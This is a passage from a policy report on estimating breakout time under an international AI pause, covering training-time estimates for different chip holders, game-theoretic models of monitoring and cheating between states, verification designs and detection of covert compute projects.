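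B saves more because it no longer has to learn to do a main run. The rerun assumes that B needs 5, 8 or 11 months to learn reinforcement learning on somebody else's model. The low value is the time DeepSeek took to get from V3 to the R1 in the earlier table, and the high value is the time it took to get from V3 to V3.2. B has less experience than DeepSeek had, but DeepSeek has since published many of its methods. B's estimate becomes 8, 15 or 22 months, so starting from an open-weight model shortens the high case by more than a year.

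Both estimates are probably too short, because they assume the free model is as good a base as the one the holder would have trained. The main run in this example takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as Kimi K2's main run.

The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much compute on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, released five months earlier. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post and therefore a weaker source, reports that Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than the base model's main run had used. If reinforcement learning took half of the FLOP instead of a fifth, A would need 74 days for training, and the open-weight model would save 17 days instead of 26.

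If better methods cut the FLOP needed threefold over a year and the number of chips stays the same, training from scratch takes A and B about 17 days instead of 50. A's middle estimate falls to 2.0 months, but B's falls only from 19.6 months to 18.5, because better methods shorten only the training. If A's stock also doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, training would take about four days. A would still need a month and a half to restart and run its experiments, unless the extra chips sped those up too.

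### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. The figures are months from the decision to the finished model.

| What changes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| Time to restart or assemble a team, low to high | 2.6–4.6 | 16.6–22.6 | 16.3–21.3 |
| Time for methods and experiments, low to high | 2.1–5.7 | 15.6–30.6 | 13.3–31.3 |
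| Utilisation, best to worst | 2.5–5.1 | 19.0–21.6 | 14.9–30.8 |
| Starting from an open-weight model | 2.3 | 14.8 | 11.8 |
| A year of threefold progress | 2.0 | 18.5 | 11.4 |
| Open-weight model and a year of progress | 1.8 | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| The model needs ten times the FLOP | 17.8 | 34.3 | 111 |

With the end point fixed, the estimate depends most on whether the holder has a team that has trained a frontier model. This is the main difference between A and B and accounts for most of the 16.5 months between them. Within each holder's estimate, the time needed for methods and experiments is the largest source of uncertainty. Utilisation matters almost as much for C, because C has so few chips, but it hardly matters for B.

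The last row shows that if the end point takes ten times as many FLOP as assumed, the estimates for A and B grow by about 15 months, nearly as much as lacking a team adds, and C's grows by almost eight years. An error of that size is easy to make. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take about ten times as much compute as Grok 4's did in July 2025.

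C would wait for better methods, gather its chips at one site or look for more chips rather than train for eight years. If the dangerous model needs that much compute, C has too few chips for the formula to describe what C would do.

### What a single number would hide

A published breakout time of "33 days" for 500,000 H100e would be arithmetically correct, but readers would conclude that A and B are equally close to a dangerous model, when their middle estimates are 17 months apart. For A, 33 days is also close to the best case, in which A restarts at once with all its experiments done.

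Publishing the middle estimates instead would make B and C look misleadingly similar, at 20 and 18 months. A year of better methods takes seven months off C's estimate but only one month off B's, so C's estimate goes out of date much faster. B's estimate could still fall sharply if B hired an experienced team.

The lowest and highest totals also need care. B's high total of almost three years assumes that hiring, learning and training all go as slowly as they plausibly could. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of going that slowly, independently of the others, all three would do so in only 1 in 8,000 cases. But they aren't independent, because a state that struggles to hire good people will also learn slowly and use its chips badly.

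A computer simulation can handle this. It draws a random value for each input from a range of likely values, calculates the breakout time and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a median and a range that contains, say, 90 percent of the outcomes. Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling this way. It found that adding up separate random draws for three parts of 2025 made the range for the year too narrow, so it gave all three parts a shared random element. An estimate for B should similarly link the draws for hiring, learning and utilisation.

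### Presenting the estimate

A published estimate should let a reader redo the calculation and change any part of it. Epoch AI does this for a much smaller run, in a footnote that gives the number of chips, their speed, the utilisation and the length of the run. An estimate of a whole breakout should include the table of stages, the order in which they can start and the basis for each duration, with any guesses marked. In the example, there is recent evidence for how long A would take to restart but none for how long B would take to hire a team.

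The headline should give a range, the end point and the main cause of the uncertainty. For A, it could read:

In late 2026, a paused developer that still had 500,000 H100e, its staff and its weights could finish a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP about three months after deciding to restart. The range is one to nine months, mainly because outsiders don't know how many experiments the developer still has to run. If the model needed ten times the compute, the middle estimate would be about 18 months.

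Someone who disagrees can identify the assumption they think is wrong and see how changing it affects the total. For example, if a critic thinks A has finished its experiments, setting that stage to zero gives about two months. The two sides can then argue about what A has done instead of about the total.

The date belongs in the headline because the estimate will become outdated. Lee expects that by the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, A's training run would take about three days.

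## How long the interval has to be

Holder A, the paused developer in the last example, would need about three months to finish its model. Whether that is long enough depends on what everyone else could do in three months. They would have to notice that A had restarted, make sure of it, agree on a response and carry it out. A breakout time is long enough only if

*breakout time > time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time for the response to take effect*

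American officials divided the problem in a similar way in 1989, when they assessed how to verify START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arms. Gan notes that they distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

Suppose inspectors visit A's site once a month, so a restart could go unnoticed for up to a month. They then need two weeks to rule out an innocent explanation, and governments need a month to agree on a response, which takes two weeks to work. These invented durations add up to three months. A just passes the test on its middle estimate of 3.1 months. On its low estimate of one month, A fails badly and could finish its model before the inspectors came back. Holder B, the state that seizes a foreign-run site, passes easily even on its low estimate of 12 months.

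The parties are safer comparing a short estimate of the breakout time with a long estimate of the delays. If they compare two middle estimates that are close, they will fail about half the time.

The time taken to decide on a response is probably the hardest delay to estimate. Inspectors lost access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council 15 months later, in September 2026. A war complicated that case, so it is a poor guide to the average delay, but it shows how long an international body can take to act on a known problem.

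The time needed for a response depends on what the other parties are afraid of. If a government fears that a rival will overtake it, it can restart its own programme. OpenAI took less than 11 days to do this after its September pause. If the government fears the dangerous model itself, it has to stop the rival's training run through sanctions, a cut in supplies or, at the extreme, an attack on the data centre. That is likely to take longer, so a breakout time long enough for restarting a programme may be too short for stopping a rival's training run.

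### Three proposals

The September proposal for a pause calls for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, to give confidence that the true figure is at least one year, the interval that the Iran deal aimed for. A year would give slow institutions time to react, and many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year, but the proposal acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The extra one or two years are a margin for error, because progress in AI is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. If the true breakout time were a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years would still leave a year to react, while an estimate of one year would leave only four months.

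So the proposal allows for an estimate that is three times too long. That is about right for the worked example, where the middle estimates for A and C were about three times their low ones. But those ranges leave out uncertainty about how much compute the dangerous model needs. If that figure is ten times too high, a threefold margin may not be enough.

A holder like A can't meet the target. Even the high estimate of its breakout time is nine months, so no pause that let A keep its chips, staff and weights would give other parties a year. According to the proposal, AI able to improve itself without human help is also one to two years away at the current pace. A breakout time of two to three years would therefore require companies to return to capabilities below today's frontier or give up many of their chips.

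Finke proposes a much shorter period, four months, but as the notice a party must give before withdrawing from an agreement. Finke considers a party that wants to leave because a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The party has to be free of the limit before the outsider finishes. The fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months, but one large data centre took only about four, so Finke chooses four. On this reasoning four months is closer to a maximum than a minimum, since a longer notice period could keep the law-abiding party bound by the limit while the outsider caught up.

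Notice still helps the parties that stay, because it warns them before the breakout begins. If A gave four months' notice and then trained its model, the others would have at least five months from the day of the notice. They could also use the time to bargain. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it changed its mind before the notice period ended.

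Four months is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites. START required six months' notice, its successor New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. Two years was a reasonable warning for a naval treaty because warships take years to build, but a developer with a running data centre could do a great deal in that time. A notice period also does not protect against a party that ignores it. Russia announced that it was suspending its part in New START instead of withdrawing from it.

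Scher and colleagues don't give a minimum length. They consider the objection that their draft treaty would leave so many chips in existence that a country could break out quickly, giving others little time to stop it. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. They kept the chips so people could go on using existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce the treaty, would be enough.

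This approach relies on shortening the delays rather than lengthening the breakout. The draft treaty would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which could cut the time to detect a breach at a declared site from a month to days. In the example above, confirming the breach, deciding what to do and responding would still take two months, and A's fastest breakout takes one. Verification alone would not be enough in that case. The parties would also have to agree beforehand how to respond to a breach, so that they didn't spend a month discussing it.

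### Why the time to respond shrinks

Breakout time can change while an agreement is in force. The September proposal and the MIRI draft would both let the authorities tighten the limits later, for instance if training methods improved. But breakout time also shrinks as chips accumulate, even if methods don't improve. Gan calculates how fast this happens in a pause between two countries. The calculation assumes that the leader stops, the follower is six months behind, and both keep installing chips, so each country's compute doubles every six months.

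At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. A year later it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. The gap stays the same, but the follower has more chips. After a year it has four times as many, which in Gan's model doubles the speed of its own research. The catch-up time doesn't halve, because much of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and extra chips don't speed that up. For a follower that relied entirely on its own research, the catch-up time would fall from six months to 1.71 over two years.

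Monitoring that was fast enough on the first day of a pause can therefore become too slow. Suppose the follower starts cheating 12 months into a 24-month pause and inspectors find out ten months later. That delay would have been short enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 it is more than a month too long.

The leader doesn't always need to detect the cheating. If only five months of the pause remain and the follower needs 5.74 months to catch up, the leader will restart on schedule while still ahead. In Gan's model, the leader is safe if either its response or the end of the pause comes before the follower catches up.

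### How much monitoring two rivals would pay for

Gan then asks whether both countries would want to keep such an agreement, given that monitoring costs money and cheating is tempting. The answer depends on what each country gets in four situations:

| Situation | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
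| It waits while the other side cheats | 0.6 |

These values come from simple assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4, and each gets half the control if both advance or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Running a programme lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. So a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and cheating when the other country doesn't respond is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

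If the other side catches the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries end up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth either 3.2 or 1.0, while complying is worth a certain 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent.

Gan treats monitoring as a steady chance of discovery each month. If *m* is the average number of findings a month and *w* is the response window in months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). (Here the window starts when the cheating does, so detection has to fit inside it.) The chance reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is 0.383, which gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

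*monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ window*

The countries would also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan subtracts 27 from a country's payoff for each unit of *m*. Neither country would accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month, because above that rate it would do better to race.

The two limits meet at a window of 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring that would deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

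| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Average time to a finding (months) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | No |

Monitoring that produces a finding every 31 months could deter a government that needs only 12 months to cheat. It doesn't have to catch most cheats, because a one-in-three risk of losing the agreement is enough to deter a government when the agreement is worth nearly as much as a successful breakout.

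### What changes the date

Changing a single input can move the end date by a year or more in either direction. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months, so no end date can be later than that.

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | It never starts |
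| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 8.94 | 10.8 |

Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the amount of monitoring the countries would accept, so they can manage with a window half as long. The agreement then holds until month 31.8, when only about four months of the pause remain. That is less time than the follower needs to catch up, and the scheduled restart protects the leader.

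Each month the leader takes to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. Matching safety research lengthens it by making the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, which gives them less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring.

The agreement is harder to keep when the follower has more compute. If the follower had as much as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at the speed that 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, which is low for China. Epoch AI's import data suggest that about 14 percent as much recent AI compute ended up in China as in the United States. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, China's own research would run at about 37 percent of the American speed. In Gan's nearest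 cases, the follower's research runs at 27 and 42 percent of the leader's speed, and the agreement holds for 8 and 2.5 months respectively. This comparison ignores rented chips, weaker Chinese hardware and the division of American compute among rival companies, but it suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for the United States and China.

When two rivals are equal, one that cheats has to gain a decisive lead. If that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never starts.

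### What the numbers can't settle

Gan calls the example illustrative and the dates "conditional boundaries", not estimates of how long a treaty would last. No evidence supports the values given to survival and control. The game covers only one round of decisions and assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, inspectors would raise false alarms, and governments would argue about the evidence. The cost of monitoring leaves out the secrets a country reveals by letting inspectors in. Gan adds that some omissions understate the incentive to keep an agreement, since countries that expect to renew it many times have more reason to comply.

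The result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be, and both very frightened governments and fairly relaxed ones would find it hard to keep the agreement going. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, which is much more pessimistic than the game's values. The leader would then rather let a cheat win than restart, so the threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat works from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts for a few days.

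Deterring a breakout also takes much less monitoring than preventing one. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of success. A government that valued winning more than Gan assumes, or that miscalculated, could still cheat and would probably succeed. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, three and a half times as much as either country would pay for.

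A longer breakout time reduces the chance that a breakout succeeds, without any extra monitoring. If both countries paid for the full 0.0556 findings a month, a breakout would succeed about half the time if it took 12 months, 26 percent of the time if it took 24, and 14 percent if it took 36. This is a better argument for a breakout time of two to three years than the frequency of top-level meetings, though it depends on the same invented cost of monitoring.

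The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. Gan varied the lag, the follower's compute, the stakes and the speed of AI progress. In every case where a country had some time to respond, that time shrank as chips accumulated. Doubling the length of the final stretch of AI development from 18 to 36 months moved the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

### The head start of whoever cheats first

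Two rivals that both have large stocks of chips can perhaps tolerate a shorter breakout time, because each can respond quickly to the other. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make this argument about a proposed security device that would let an AI chip's owner prove what the chip had done, or would stop the chip from running forbidden work.

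In their model, two states have an agreement and either could cheat. The agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1*

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable unless the first to cheat has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56 percent, so a small head start would be enough to break the agreement. The paper acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the value assigned to winning.

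A chance of 50 percent means that cheating first brings no advantage, so the most stable agreement keeps this chance closest to 50 percent. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would usually be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. Under verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can restart at once. If the chips enforce the rules and one state secretly finds a way around them, the other still has to unlock its own chips while the cheater extends its lead. The exception is a case in which a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they didn't consider plausible in 2025.

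The drawback is that everyone keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement fails, the race that follows could be extremely fast. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work on the AI Futures Project's scenario, attributes a similar objection to the researcher Tom Davidson. He says the deal adds "dry tinder", because if it broke down, countries could quickly use the compute they had installed during the pause for capability research.

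A small head start is therefore a good test of whether two rivals can trust each other, but it does little to protect anyone from the model itself. If one side cheats and the other responds by restarting its own training, two states are racing towards a dangerous model instead of one. A country with no AI programme can't respond that way, so it would need a breakout time long enough for somebody to stop the cheater's run.

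## Monitoring the interval, including secret projects

Other parties have more time to respond if they notice a breakout earlier, even if the breakout takes just as long. A state that starts with nothing has to get chips, find power, hire people and train a model, and each step leaves traces. A paused developer like holder A has only the last step left, so outsiders would see little before training started.

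### What to watch at each stage

Nobody seems to have measured how often these signs are false, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Sign | How early it comes | How often it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought, moved or missing | Months or years before training | Often, because companies resell, repair and miscount chips |
| New power supply or construction | Four months to two years before a site opens | Very often, because most new data centres are ordinary businesses |
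| Researchers hired, or gone from public view | Up to nine months before a team is ready | Often, because researchers change jobs a lot |
| Chips switched from customers to training | Within days of the start of training | Seldom for inspectors on site, often for anyone else |
| A new model | After training ends | Seldom, but it comes too late |

Small chip purchases are hard to spot. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, covers Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were easy to overlook because they were often a small part of large mixed orders. At the same price, 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. A purchase that large is harder to hide, but a secret project is unlikely to publish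 its contracts, and Epoch AI thinks much smuggling goes undetected. Gaps in the accounts can also come from honest mistakes, such as Epoch AI counting Oracle's chips twice.

Construction can give an early warning that is hard to interpret. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* summarises a Bloomberg News investigation into plans to install 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in Xinjiang. People familiar with American smuggling investigations told Bloomberg they hadn't known about the project. They also doubted any smuggling network could bring 100,000 chips to one place. The plans came to light before the chips arrived, but nobody could tell whether the chips would ever arrive.

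Hiring is a useful sign for a state like holder B, which would have to recruit abroad for months. It is a weaker sign for a secret project that borrows staff from a domestic company. Outsiders might notice that some well-known researchers had stopped publishing, but leading companies already publish less than they used to.

An open switch from serving customers to training is easy to see because the customers lose their service, but a hidden switch is harder to detect from outside. MIRI says that training and ordinary use produce different patterns of power draw and network traffic, and that verifiers could learn a site's patterns if its owner gave them temporary access to sample workloads. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to recognise than the main training run because it looks more like serving customers.

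A new model is the clearest sign of a prohibited training run but the least useful. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that finding the run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

### What the verification designs can see

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification broadly as one party's ability to attest to what another is doing. For AI, this includes claims about training runs, safety tests, how a model is used and how much compute a party has.

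Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divide the job into four checks:

- that a developer's reports of how it made its models are true;
- that the reported models, data and code follow the rules;
- that known data centres aren't doing large amounts of unreported work;
- that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

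The last two matter most for breakout. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it wouldn't detect someone running a stolen model on a few machines.

The main method for monitoring known data centres is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the paper behind MIRI's summary. The site keeps a register of what its chips do. Verifiers check the register, partly by rerunning some of the computations on machines that both sides trust, and then work out whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation.

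Suppose a site has 100,000 H100e, which gives it 72 million chip-hours a month, and verifiers can account for 95 percent of them. The other 3.6 million equal 5,000 chips running full time. At 35 percent utilisation, those chips would take about nine years to do a training run the size of Grok 4's, but less than a week to do one of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Whether 95 percent is good enough therefore depends on the size of run chosen as the end point.

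Scher and Thiergart recommend guarding against hidden sites by tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. They favour this approach because only a few companies make the chips, a secret data centre may be hard to find, and better methods for training across several sites would make small data centres useful. Verifiers would count the existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and then make sure that none disappeared.

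The designs differ in what they can detect and how soon anyone could use them.

| Design | What it can see | What it misses | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | The number and location of declared chips | Undeclared chips, and what any chip is computing | Usable now |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Research, training runs and internal messages | Projects elsewhere | Usable now, at a high cost in secrets |
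| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation, including hidden sites | Small, loyal groups | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they work |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | What it is computing, and false reports from a chip whose security has failed | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Devices that record network traffic or power use | Whether reported work matches real activity | Sites without the devices | Prototypes and research |
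| Logs made inside the chips | The most detail about what they compute | Older chips, and chips from a maker the verifier can't trust | Unsolved technical problems |

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers. One uses features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a state would then have to defeat all six to cheat. For now, a determined state could probably get around the first three.

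Other designs are at an early stage too. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that owners could add to existing data centres without revealing their secrets, but it is a draft that includes a request for corrections from specialists.

People disagree about how much verification is possible today. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, say that nobody could currently verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, say that verification could start now. They would let American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records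 of chip use, question staff and watch the work in progress.

The two methods differ mainly in how much each side would have to reveal. Harack and colleagues assume that states will use AI for military and intelligence work and won't accept a method that exposes it. Choussat and Khoja assume that frightened governments would accept the exposure. Their method would work well for a paused developer, because a large training run would be very hard to hide from people who can read its logs. It doesn't cover projects outside the inspected companies, so they would look for those by checking chip makers' records against declared stocks.

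### Combining weak signs

A secret project has to avoid notice in every way, every month, until it finishes. Take holder C, which has 100,000 H100e at about ten sites. Suppose that in any month chip accounts have a 2 percent chance of exposing it, satellite pictures and power records 1 percent, missing researchers 1 percent, whistleblowers 3 percent and intelligence services 3 percent. These rates are invented. If the signs are independent, the chance that all five miss it in a given month is

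0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.904

so

*chance of finding it within n months = 1 − 0.904^n*

In the earlier example, confirming a breach, agreeing on a response and carrying it out took two months, so the useful figure is the chance of finding the project at least two months before it finishes. C's low, middle and high estimates were about 7, 18 and 52 months. The table adds a much faster project for comparison.

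| Time the project takes | Found before it finishes | Found at least two months before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 10% |
| 7 months | 51% | 40% |
| 18 months | 84% | 80% |
| 52 months | over 99% | over 99% |

The best single source would detect the 18-month project in time in only 39 percent of cases, about half as often as all five sources together. Even all five would usually miss a three-month project.

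Assuming independence is optimistic, because a government that hides its chips well will probably choose its staff carefully too. If there is an even chance that the project is hidden well enough to cut every monthly detection rate to a quarter of the figure above, the chance of finding the 18-month project in time drops from 80 percent to 57 percent.

The risk of false alarms also delays a response. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a secret project, and that each sign is three times as likely to appear if the project exists. One sign raises the chance to 14 percent, two to 32 percent, three to 59 percent and four to 81 percent. Few governments would impose sanctions after the first sign, and many would wait for the third or fourth. Waiting uses up part of the response window, so an estimator should count the two months from when the evidence becomes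 convincing, not from the first sign.

Monitoring can deter a breakout without being this good. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even a powerful cheat wants to stay hidden, so deterrence depends on the likelihood of detection multiplied by the harm the cheat would suffer if caught. Together, the five invented sources detect a project at a rate of about 0.10 a month, more than the 0.03 to 0.07 that deters cheating in Gan's example.

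### How large a secret project could be

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction, but the team still had to estimate how much cheating the deal could withstand. The median estimate in its supplement on covert projects is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. One author thinks an American project could divert a similar share, though the team has studied that case less closely.

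At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100e, so monitors would have needed to account for 99.5 percent of the world's compute to keep a hidden stock below 100,000 H100e, the amount holder C has. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world by the start of 2029. Monitors would then need to account for 99.95 percent to meet the same limit, and missing 0.5 percent would leave about a million H100e hidden.

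Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. The other 1 percent came to about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, twice what C has. A member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under the team's draft treaty. At one site, 10,000 H100e would take four and a half years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and 500,000 would take about a month, so the guess doesn't settle whether hidden chips would be dangerous. Hidden stocks would shrink as chips failed, provided nobody could replace them.

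The danger of a hidden stock also depends on what everyone else is doing. Under *AI 2040*, supervised developers keep making progress with far more chips, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up. In a complete pause, a hidden project only has to reach a fixed level and can take its time.

One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e. A reader asked why the project should need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. The team answered that the project would have far less compute, since about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research, 200 times the project's total. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project would work at about a fourteenth of the world's speed and need 14 years to do a year's work. That is close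 to the scenario's timing, but the project would need only seven years to match a year's work by a single developer with a quarter of the world's research compute. Both figures leave out anything the project learned from published research.

One author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets close enough to force the other parties to act, at about 20 percent, but also says that the chance of either side attempting a significant project may be low. Both can be true only if most attempts would succeed. If the chance of an attempt were 30 percent, for example, two-thirds of attempts would have to succeed. Yet the team also said that monitors would very likely detect a project of the size in the scenario, although it was less sure of this. Detection might often come too late, but 20 percent looks high unless attempts are fairly likely.

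In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it needs. He notes that its authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and give a deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Those estimates don't make the 0.5 percent wrong, but the 20 percent applies only if governments sign the deal and build the monitoring. The AI Futures Project's plan would let governments see how everyone uses compute, but critics complain that it has no procedure for deciding how to respond.

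MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a secret project that trains one model across many small sites. The paper describes a gap in the draft treaty's definition of a monitored cluster, which MIRI closed by counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. MIRI's simulations suggest that this change nearly doubles the cost of such a project and requires five times as many sites. The project would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI expects that somebody would report it. The figures are rough because the simulations extend published results to sizes that nobody has tried. The argument about technicians is more reliable, but it doesn't apply to a project like C, which has only about ten sites.

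### When better monitoring reveals too much

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could help settle the doubtful cases, but they could also spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

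Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, thinks AI agreements face a worse version of this problem. A data centre may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies at once. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and which sites do secret work. If a rival analysed them with better AI, even harmless-looking records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. So the inspected state restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying, so better monitoring can make agreement less likely.

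Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets leak anyway, through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. This is fairly convincing for training methods, which often spread within months, but much less so for military work. A slow, partial leak also reveals less than handing a rival's inspectors everything at once.

Daley proposes designing the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also wants joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. A scientific group did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and an AI version would need much shorter cycles. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the AI Futures Project's monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost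 of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

Openness can also help the secret projects that monitoring is meant to catch. An *AI 2040* author has estimated this trade-off for three policies.

| Policy | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world | Progress that a secret project could use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all training code and methods | 90% | 38% |
| Let isolated auditors release agreed findings | 40% | 24% |
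| Keep the auditors' findings almost entirely secret | 0% | 7% |

These are personal estimates, but they show that an agreement could make its known data centres easier to trust while also speeding up secret projects. The author prefers full publication because it would help regulators and outside researchers make better decisions, and expects hidden projects to be too small for their gains to outweigh that benefit. This preference depends heavily on the 0.5 percent estimate. If a hidden project could get several times as many chips, the second policy would look better.

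### When to redo the estimate

If a holder is still adding chips and methods are improving freely, an estimator should redo the calculation every three months. At the rates used earlier for chips and methods, training time drops by about 40 percent in that time. If inspectors have frozen the holder's stock and the holder's research has stopped, once a year is enough.

Some events should trigger a new estimate at once:

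- a developer releases a stronger open-weight model, or someone steals a leading model's weights;
- chips go missing, or a large new site starts running;
- an experienced team moves to a holder that didn't have one;
- developers report a lasting increase in the pace of their research;
- inspectors lose access, or monitoring equipment stops working.

After inspectors lose access, the last verified count becomes a minimum. A stock that was growing 2.6-fold a year could be about 1.6 times as large after six months without inspections, and the estimate should use the larger number until the next count. The IAEA's missing centrifuge records for Iran show that such a gap may be permanent.

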